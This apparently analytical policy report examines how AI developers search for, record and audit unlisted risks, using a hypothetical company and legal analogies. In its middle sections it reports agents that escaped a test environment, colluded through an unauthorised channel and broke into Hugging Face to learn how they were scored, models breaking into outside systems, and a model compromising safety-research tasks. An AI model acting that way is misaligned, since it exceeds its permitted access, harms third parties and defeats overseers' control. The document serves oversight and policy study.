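Published frameworks contain almost none of this. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies between 0% and 10% for commitments to identify unknown risks. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none described a process meant to discover new kinds of risk. The scores count only written commitments, so a company with an excellent private search would score as badly as one with no search. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits.

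*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, similarly observes that frameworks often leave basic matters implicit, including how the company defines risk and why it chose its thresholds. International risk-management standards, by contrast, emphasise justifying criteria and identifying risks systematically and comprehensively.

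Anthropic publishes more than most of its competitors. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Anthropic describes the policy as "not designed to be comprehensive" and covers its legal duties in separate documents, chiefly its Frontier Compliance Framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, found that neither document specifies measures for identifying new kinds of risk before release. The compliance framework does list ways of gathering information: literature reviews, experts, internal research, monitoring of released models and incident investigations. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, Anthropic adds tests for emergent capabilities and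 says it uses outside experts to make its risk identification robust. These documents show which methods Anthropic uses, but not how much of each it did for a given model or what it dismissed.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which explain its view of the overall danger from its models. The contents page of the February 2026 report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model might cause harm, such as sabotaging research at another AI developer. A section called "Other pathways" follows and takes up about a page. It is a sensible place to show what else the company considered, but it covers only other routes to one listed risk, misalignment. The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's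 directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

OpenAI's published account is more general. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, is also the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the Code. OpenAI describes "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, which draw on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, other experts and governments. It then names the four risks it currently covers, which are the same four that the Code specifies. The summary doesn't name any candidate risk that OpenAI considered and rejected, or explain how OpenAI decides that it has searched enough, though the full framework may.

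OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, mentions red teaming and payments to outsiders who report bugs as ways to find unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats. But the Future of Life Institute's summary places this work in OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems, which sounds closer to looking for security holes than to asking what a new model might do to society. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), dated 31 July, describes the company's support for the Code. It mentions system cards (technical reports published with new models), outside testers and OpenAI's two frameworks, but no search for risks beyond the four listed risks.

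Google DeepMind commits to continuing to look for other domains in which severe risks may arise, but gives no timetable. Mistral, a French developer that has signed the Code, had no public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The Code requires publication only in limited circumstances, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a full framework without publishing it, which would leave people outside the office with nothing to check.

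Meta has not signed the Code, yet it describes the most concrete procedure of the group. It holds workshops with experts, including outside experts where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new ways of reaching known ones. If a workshop finds any, Meta designs new tests for them. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Candidate 7 would probably fail at least two of those conditions, no matter how many users it harmed.

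### What newer versions changed

Companies have revised their documents several times since Stelling and colleagues scored them, mostly without adding a way to search for unlisted risks. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reported that Anthropic's policy had no pre-release measures for finding new kinds of risk, and the Institute reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's newer documents in July 2026. Its descriptions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on this point are also nearly unchanged. Google's recent revisions added manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company to its list, but they don't explain how Google would find risks that are still unlisted.

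The Risk Reports are an improvement in one respect, because readers can see when a developer changes a verdict. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its 14 August report that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while filters against biological weapons were off, and it downgraded a safety verdict from February. Readers could compare the two verdicts because Anthropic had published the first one with a date. Biological weapons are a listed risk, but a dated list of dismissed candidate risks would allow the same comparison for unlisted ones.

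A longer system card does not always make a claim easier to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the new card with four of Anthropic's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the new card's strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, on large computing budgets or on model settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

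They also found unfavorable results beneath reassuring headlines. The card includes a test by a British government institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Someone who read only the summary might miss that result. The same could happen with a search record if Larkfield wrote a reassuring first page and put the psychologist's objection on page 140.

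Simula also found that Anthropic had built in a hidden safeguard that makes the model weaker at advanced work, without explicitly telling users. If Larkfield did the same, an auditor who tried to repeat its sessions through the public product would unknowingly test a weaker model, and finding no problem would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The record's entry for model versions should therefore identify the exact version the teams searched, and the auditor needs access to that version.

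### The Hugging Face break-in as a check on earlier lists

An incident in July 2026 offers a rare chance to compare a developer's list of risks with a real event. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

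OpenAI's framework from two months earlier had covered the general danger. It defined loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user", and its risk tiers accounted for a model's potential for unauthorised action. It also included running models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections, but listed this as protection against insider threats, a heading that otherwise concerns employees and contractors.

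The particular scenario, in which a large group of agents cooperates to attack an outside company during a test, is much harder to find. The framework's section on cyberattacks concentrates on models that help malicious people, and its section on loss of control describes a single model that hides its actions, plants subtle flaws or gathers resources. Neither describes this scenario. Others had published parts of it. In its August 2025 example framework, METR told developers to consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems, and also named weak oversight and poor infrastructure security. METR did not combine these into a scenario like the one that followed.

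Whether this counts as a miss depends on how specific a list has to be. If broad categories are enough, OpenAI had no unlisted risk to find, because loss of control was already listed. If the list has to include specific scenarios, the public framework omits this one. But OpenAI also refers to internal threat models that the framework doesn't set out in full, so its staff may have described the scenario in an unpublished document.

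A search record from the spring would show what went wrong. If nobody raised the scenario, the search was at fault. If someone raised it and a manager called it far-fetched, the dismissal was at fault, and officials could read the reason and judge whether it was sensible at the time. If OpenAI accepted the scenario and prepared for it, the search worked but the containment failed. Each failure needs a different remedy, and the public documents don't show which occurred.

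Even a clear miss would be weak evidence that the whole search was poor. Suppose there were 20 real scenarios to find and the searchers had an independent 90% chance of finding each one. They would miss at least one about 88% of the time, and the ones they missed would be the most likely to turn into incidents, because nobody had prepared for them. An official would learn more from the pattern of several misses. If all of them involved groups of agents, for example, the searchers were probably bad at finding that kind of scenario.

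The summer's incidents did lead to one visible reassessment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Larkfield could add a similar event to its own list, so that the team reopens any dismissal that relied on a test if that test stops distinguishing a new model from the last one.

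### The case against full records

Companies have reasonable objections to keeping all these records. The easiest to answer is that it takes too much time. If each of Larkfield's 25 files takes four hours to write, they add 100 hours to a 3,100-hour search, or about 3%. The time would be harder to justify if the teams raised 2,500 trivial ideas and had to write up every one. Larkfield could limit full files to candidates that would be serious if real, and give each of the others a single line. An auditor could read a random sample of those lines to check that nothing serious was among them.

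Trade secrets are a better argument against publishing a record than against keeping one. Larkfield's candidates might reveal a product it hasn't announced, and the entry on model versions might help a competitor guess how the company trains its models. But the AI Office can read a record that isn't public. A company can also have its redactions checked. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* because they were commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model. It showed the full text to METR, an outside organization, and to an internal review team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

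Hazardous detail is a more serious problem for unlisted risks than for listed ones, because a good file on a new danger might give a criminal an idea that nobody else has had, whereas a report on a familiar danger mostly repeats what specialists know. A collection of such files would also be a target for theft. Larkfield could record the type of harm, the evidence and the reason for dismissal in the main file, and keep any instructions in a separate, restricted one. This would make the record harder to audit, because the auditor would need clearance for the most important parts, but it doesn't justify having no record.

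Fear of liability is the hardest objection to answer. If Candidate 7 turns out to be real, the file proves that Larkfield knew about the danger, tested it poorly and overruled a psychologist. A company that never wrote the idea down could say nobody had thought of it. Staff who understand this may raise their concerns only in conversation, or word them so vaguely that the file is useless.

The search itself would also find less, because a concern raised only in conversation reaches fewer colleagues and nobody has to give a reason for ignoring it. Meanwhile, the record would look better. If Larkfield's teams left their ten most alarming candidates out of the record, an official would see 15 mild ones, all with sensible reasons for dismissal.

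Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed public commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. That argument works fairly well for promises that managers publish, but less well for an engineer's tentative worry, which the company needs to hear before anyone knows whether it is right. Larkfield could let staff submit candidate risks anonymously. Regulators could help more by treating a reasoned but mistaken dismissal much more leniently than a missing file, because otherwise cautious employees would be safest writing nothing down.

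## How outside auditors judge the quality of a search

Larkfield's search record is the company's own account, so an official may want an outside auditor to check it. The auditor could ask whether Larkfield followed its procedure, whether the procedure was good enough to find a serious unlisted risk, or whether Larkfield is right that there is none. The answers can differ, since Larkfield could follow a poor procedure exactly.

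### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts, defines two levels of confidence that an auditor can offer. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that a claim is correct in every important respect. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, often mainly questioning staff and looking for figures that don't fit, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong.

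A clean limited-assurance report means that the auditor also searched and found nothing. An auditor who spent two afternoons at Larkfield could truthfully report that nothing came to light, so an official should consider the auditor's detection rate as well as Larkfield's.

An auditor could give reasonable assurance that Larkfield followed its procedure. Larkfield sent the auditor its plan on the day managers signed it, and most of the later steps left evidence. For instance, the auditor can probably determine from file logs whether Team A opened Team B's list before 4 May.

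Giving assurance that the procedure was good enough is harder. Both levels of assurance require suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that two competent auditors would apply in much the same way. The Code supplies a few, so an auditor could check, for instance, that the teams considered every example in its appendix. But "thorough enough to find a serious risk" is too vague to serve as a benchmark. The auditor can still give a reasoned expert opinion on that question. An accountant wouldn't call this assurance, but an official may find it more useful than a formal certificate.

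The standard sets no figure for reasonable assurance, but suppose the official takes it to mean at most a 5% chance that Larkfield's conclusion is wrong, and starts from a 20% chance of a serious unlisted risk. Larkfield's search and the auditor's own testing would then need a combined detection rate of about 79% for every kind of serious risk. Larkfield's search detected at best 75% of the planted problems, all of which were flaws in the model. No auditor could honestly give reasonable assurance that the model poses no unlisted risk. An auditor could give limited assurance after some independent testing, but it would mean little more than that someone else had also looked. An auditor could give reasonable assurance of a much narrower claim, such as that a named behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.1% of sessions like the ones Larkfield ran.

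### Five checks on Larkfield's search

An auditor can pick entries from a candidate list and look for the evidence behind each one, which shows that the entries are genuine but not what is missing. To find missing entries, the auditor should start from the places where staff express worries, such as chat channels, bug reports and exit interviews, and trace each concern to the list. This catches concerns that somebody lost, watered down or left out on purpose. At OpenAI in April 2025, it would have turned up the staff discussions of sycophancy. Even if the auditor picks 30 concerns at random and finds all 30 on Larkfield's list, up to 10% of all concerns could still be missing from it, by the rule of three.

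To test the dismissals, the auditor gives an outside expert the evidence on a candidate, without Larkfield's verdict, and asks for an independent verdict. This can catch honest misjudgements as well as those that suit Larkfield. An expert who knows that Larkfield dismissed everything may be inclined to agree, so it would help to mix in a few invented candidates that clearly should be accepted.

Sampling works badly on a list of 25. If Larkfield wrongly dismissed one candidate and the expert re-examines ten at random, the sample has only a 40% chance of including that one. The expert might as well read all 25, and the auditor can save sampling for long lists of trivial ideas. If the expert reaches a different verdict, that doesn't prove Larkfield made a mistake, since the teams that analysed the ammonia store also disagreed about which hazards mattered most. But Larkfield would have to answer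 the expert's reasons, and it would struggle to do so for Candidate 7, the lonely users.

Repeating part of the search can expose carelessness, bad luck or invented results. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases of its models breaking into outside systems. AI agents first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the scan had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Preparing to show the material to an outsider was enough to make staff go back through it, so METR did not have to find the missed incident itself.

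Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and the scan's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. For a similar reason, an auditor repeating part of Larkfield's search should choose which part to repeat, because Larkfield would be tempted to offer its best work.

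Interviews with people who disagreed can reveal pressure and doubts that were never recorded in the file. Larkfield's psychologist might tell an auditor that the one-line objection in the file began as three pages, or that the head of policy had already decided. The auditor should also talk to some of the searchers who recorded no dissent, and to anyone who has left. These conversations are useful only if people feel safe having them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, citing breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, but an auditor at any company would have reason to worry that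 similar fears could affect interviews.

Finally, the auditor can compare hours and access with the plan. Larkfield claims 3,100 hours from nine people over ten weeks, or about 34 hours a week each, which is plausible for people who did almost nothing else. If the calendars of the four security engineers show that they spent April preparing the launch, the figure is wrong. The auditor might also find from access logs that the psychologist never opened the version of the model with long-term memory. With these comparisons, the auditor can detect a search that was done only as a formality or cut back without disclosure, but not whether a team spent its 3,100 hours looking in the wrong places.

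### METR's review of Anthropic's verdict on misalignment

In October 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, but sharply criticised the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, had based this conclusion on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

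Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic later gave METR staff, because Anthropic had engaged them before granting it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusion after receiving Anthropic's comments.

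Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe even if its goals are bad. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

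That doubt is the most useful part of the review for anyone judging a search, because an answer of "low" contains little information if the method would probably give it whether the risk was low or high. METR was reassured by a low starting estimate, p, rather than a high detection rate, d. Such reassurance is short-lived, because p can rise with each new model and a weak search does little to lower it again.

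The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful member of the public would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR couldn't show readers the examples, but by reporting that they were unfavorable, it gave readers a reason to lower their trust.

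METR has reached similar verdicts on another danger, that AI might automate research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR had much fuller access in the autumn, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

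An official who read only METR's verdicts could conclude that Anthropic's assessments were sound, when METR had mostly concluded that Anthropic's models were not yet very dangerous. To avoid the same confusion, an auditor of Larkfield should report separately on Larkfield's conclusion and on its search.

METR's task was easier because misalignment is a listed risk. The reviewers could ask what a model would need to be able to do to cause that harm, and judge that it couldn't yet do it. Nobody can make that argument about a danger nobody has described, so Larkfield's auditor would have no low starting estimate of the risk, and the quality of the search would matter more. The part of Anthropic's report closest to such a search is the claim about having considered enough ways for things to go wrong, which takes up about two pages and still concerns misalignment. METR also asked whether the methods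 would have produced different results if the risk had been there, and an auditor can ask the same about a search for unlisted risks.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

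OpenAI then reached agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for narrower projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and warns that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

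| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access | Broad, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and models relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
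| Company's control over publication | No veto. Can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions. Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Reviewers at both companies can tell the public when redactions affect what they can show. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see the findings withheld from the public.

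The terms of access affect how well assessors could check Larkfield's search. METR's team could in principle trace staff concerns and interview dissenters at Anthropic, but both would be difficult at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee who thinks a manager suppressed a concern is unlikely to welcome.

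The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a case for this, since gossip can be wrong and a misunderstanding could do real damage. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is useful, but readers would learn only that information is missing.

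OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its plan for METR is in one respect closer to a repeated search than any of the others. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would choose what to look for within the agreed limits.

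None of the OpenAI projects covers risks such as emotional dependence or concentration of power. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so METR could examine how Anthropic looks for unlisted risks, but the announced terms do not require this.

Even with broad access, an auditor may be unable to show why it reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions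 made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster. An audit of dismissed risks would have the same problem with any risk too sensitive to publish.

### Proposals for grading audits

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that an independent outsider assess whether a company complies with its own safety framework. They set out options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the company discloses, how the findings affect its decisions and when reviews take place. For each, they suggest minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so a company could start small. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes embarrass the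 company.

A compliance review checks whether a developer followed its procedure. For unlisted risks, the review's value depends on what the developer committed to in its framework, and most developers commit to almost nothing. A company that had committed only to "consider a wide range of risks" would pass after one short discussion. Larkfield's signed plan would be a much better basis for a review, because it commits the company to 14 sources, two separate teams and a stopping rule.

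*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

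These levels would help an official interpret a clean audit of Larkfield. At the lowest level, the auditor would probably have to take Larkfield's word that the candidate list was complete. At the highest, the auditor could discover omissions, perhaps by monitoring the systems staff use to raise concerns. A higher level makes concealment harder but does not help anyone think of new risks, so an auditor who could not be deceived could still approve an honest search by nine people who never thought of the risk.

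Anthropic has its own three tiers for outside evaluators, based only on access and publication rights. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the higher tiers get more information and can publish without approval. The top tier therefore does not indicate a better safety record.

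### Standards, money and blind spots

Auditors have no agreed standard for judging these searches. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether Larkfield's ten weeks of searching were enough, and Larkfield could hire the more lenient one. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions at OpenAI. AEF-1 makes it easier to see how much freedom an evaluator had, but it doesn't specify how well a developer should search.

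One option is to ask auditors to report facts without giving an overall opinion, as accountants sometimes do when they carry out checks that the parties have agreed in advance. The AI Office and Larkfield could agree on tracing 30 concerns, getting a second opinion on all 25 dismissals and interviewing four searchers. The auditor might report that 28 of the 30 concerns were on the list and describe the other two, and the official would decide whether that was good enough. After a few dozen such reports, the AI Office would know what an ordinary search looks like and could reasonably start writing a standard from that. Companies might prepare for exactly those checks, so the auditor should keep some of the choices secret until the day of the audit.

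An older problem is that an auditor whom Larkfield pays and can replace has a reason to judge it favorably. This has become more pressing since six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Some evaluators avoid payment. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR says that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI project either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

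An auditor that refuses payment can still lack independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. He notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dependence on access is harder to escape than dependence on fees, because an evaluator that loses access loses most of what makes its work valuable, whoever funds it.

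A regulator can reduce both kinds of dependence by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a levy on all developers. Larkfield could then no longer pick a friendly firm or dismiss a strict one. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92, and a developer that denies them access risks a fine. Until a similar arrangement covers routine audits, publishing the terms of each engagement at least lets readers see who could end it.

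Reviewers may also share the developer's blind spots. The organisations now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI specialise mainly in how models behave, and many of their staff read the same papers as the people they are checking. They can still find new problems. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But both sides already knew to look for that kind of weakness, and an equally skilled auditor reviewing Larkfield might never think to ask about grief.

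Audit teams can also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents, which would leave little time for subjects outside its expertise.

A regulator could require a mixed audit team, with a psychologist or a labour economist alongside the machine-learning specialists, and test the auditors with planted problems, such as a serious concern hidden among Larkfield's staff messages. The auditors should also write their own list of candidate risks before they open Larkfield's. Suppose they list 12, and eight of those are also among Larkfield's 25. The capture-recapture formula estimates that there are about 37 or 38 candidates in all, and the two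 lists together contain 29. The four new candidates are more informative than that rough total. If three of them concern children, Larkfield should search that area again with someone who has worked with children.

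## How other legal duties to search are judged when nothing is found

Courts and engineers in other fields have had to decide for decades whether someone who found nothing had searched properly. American judges face the question when a government agency can't find a document, or when the buyer of a polluted site says it seemed clean. Makers of automated cars have to argue that few unforeseen dangerous situations remain. European manufacturers can sometimes avoid liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have discovered it. An official judging a search under the Code could borrow from each of these rules, though none of them sets the standard for it.

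### Missing government records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from federal agencies. If an agency says it has none, the requester can sue, and the agency must show that its search was "reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, used that wording in *Weisberg v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1983). The agency doesn't have to prove that the records don't exist. Other appeals courts also require only a search that is reasonable in scope and intensity, as the Tenth Circuit has observed.

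Harold Weisberg first sued in 1970 for the FBI's laboratory tests on evidence from the assassination of President Kennedy. One missing item was a plate from a test on a lead smear, which an FBI agent thought the laboratory had discarded during a clear-out. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit found this explanation plausible but would not rely on it, because the FBI had documented its search so poorly. Another agent's sworn statements did not identify the files searched or who searched them, and gave Weisberg too little detail to challenge the method. That agent then searched again and answered questions under oath. In 1983, the same court ruled for the FBI, although the plate was still missing. An agency that presents convincing evidence of a thorough search does not have to establish what happened to each missing item.

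Larkfield's belief that its model is harmless resembles the FBI's theory about the plate. The belief may well be true, but an official has little reason to accept it until Larkfield shows how it searched.

The court also limited what the FBI had to do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1983), the FBI did not have to search its Dallas office, because it had established in a sworn statement that this would be fruitless. Nor did it have to repeat tests whose results it couldn't find. The limit on repeating tests would not suit AI, because FOIA covers records that already exist, while much of a search for unlisted risks consists of running new tests.

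The D.C. Circuit's *Oglesby v. the United States Department of the Army* (1990) sets out what a sworn statement must contain. Carl Oglesby, a journalist, had asked six agencies for records on Reinhard Gehlen, a Nazi general who allegedly worked for the Americans after the war. The State Department found nothing, and said in its statement only that staff had followed customary practice and searched the record system "most likely" to hold the information. The court required the search terms, the type of search, and an assurance that staff had searched every file likely to contain the records. The department had at least to explain why no other system was likely to hold them.

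Larkfield's sentence about following "a structured process" would fail for the same reason, and adding a long account of the results would not fix it. In a later case that appears in CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law, the court faulted the Justice Department's National Security Division for describing what its search had found instead of how it had searched.

Even a detailed statement can fail if the agency ignored an obvious lead. Carlos Valencia-Lucena had piloted a plane that dropped containers of cocaine into the sea, and he wanted pages from the logbook of the Coast Guard ship that seized them. The Coast Guard searched its headquarters, its Miami district and a records centre in New Jersey. It told him that the records might be in a federal centre in Georgia, but gave him the address instead of searching there itself. There was also no indication that anyone had asked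 the ship's captain, who Valencia-Lucena said had brought the logbook to the trial. The D.C. Circuit found the search inadequate on both grounds in *Valencia-Lucena v. United States Coast Guard* (1999). It also rejected the argument that the Coast Guard routinely destroyed such logs after two years, because a general claim doesn't establish what happened to a particular log.

A search can be adequate even if it misses something that exists. In *Iturralde v. Comptroller of the Currency* (FindLaw), a 2003 decision of the same court, the State Department had failed to find a report that one of its own bureaus had published ten years earlier. The court still ruled for the department. It judged the search by its methods, since documents get lost and even a thorough search can miss one. The requester had not identified an office that staff should have searched, an official they should have asked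 or a clue they had ignored. The ruling protects careless searchers less than it appears to, because the department's statement never confirmed under oath that anyone had searched the bureau's files, but the requester raised that objection too late.

An official could also ask Larkfield which sources it left out, whom it failed to ask and which clues it ignored. Larkfield's known gaps are a good place to start, because they resemble the records centre in Georgia. Larkfield admits in its record that no test lasted longer than two weeks and that no searcher had worked with children, so it has identified places where a risk might be. An agency that has identified a place where records might be has to look there unless the burden would be undue. Larkfield should likewise look or explain why it can't.

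The Coast Guard lost partly because it had been candid about Georgia, which might tempt a company to leave its own list of gaps blank.

The comparison fails in one respect, because nobody can send Larkfield a sample of a risk that nobody has thought of, whereas Valencia-Lucena could attach sample pages from the logbook he wanted.

### Contaminated land

Under CERCLA, a United States federal law, a buyer of polluted land becomes liable for the clean-up on taking ownership, even if somebody else caused the pollution decades earlier, as LexisNexis' *The Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense in Bankruptcy* explains. The law protects some buyers who made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. They include innocent landowners, who looked, found nothing and had no reason to know of the pollution.

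The US federal regulation *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005) is far more detailed than the Code's Measure 2.1. A qualified expert must interview owners and occupants, study historical sources and government records, and inspect the site and neighbouring properties. The buyer must also compare the price with what the land would be worth if it were uncontaminated, presumably because a low price may mean that the seller knows about contamination.

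The expert needs three years of relevant experience with a suitable licence, five with a science or engineering degree, or ten with neither. The expert signs a declaration that the inquiries followed the rules, and gives an opinion on whether the inquiries revealed signs of pollution. The written report must also identify any data gaps (required information that the expert could not get despite an honest effort) and comment on how much they matter. If the gaps are too large for the expert to reach an opinion, the expert must state this in writing.

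Larkfield lists the two-week limit on its tests in its record but doesn't work out what that limit means for Candidate 7, the lonely users who withdraw from their friends. A land expert with a similar gap would have had to say how much it weakened their opinion.

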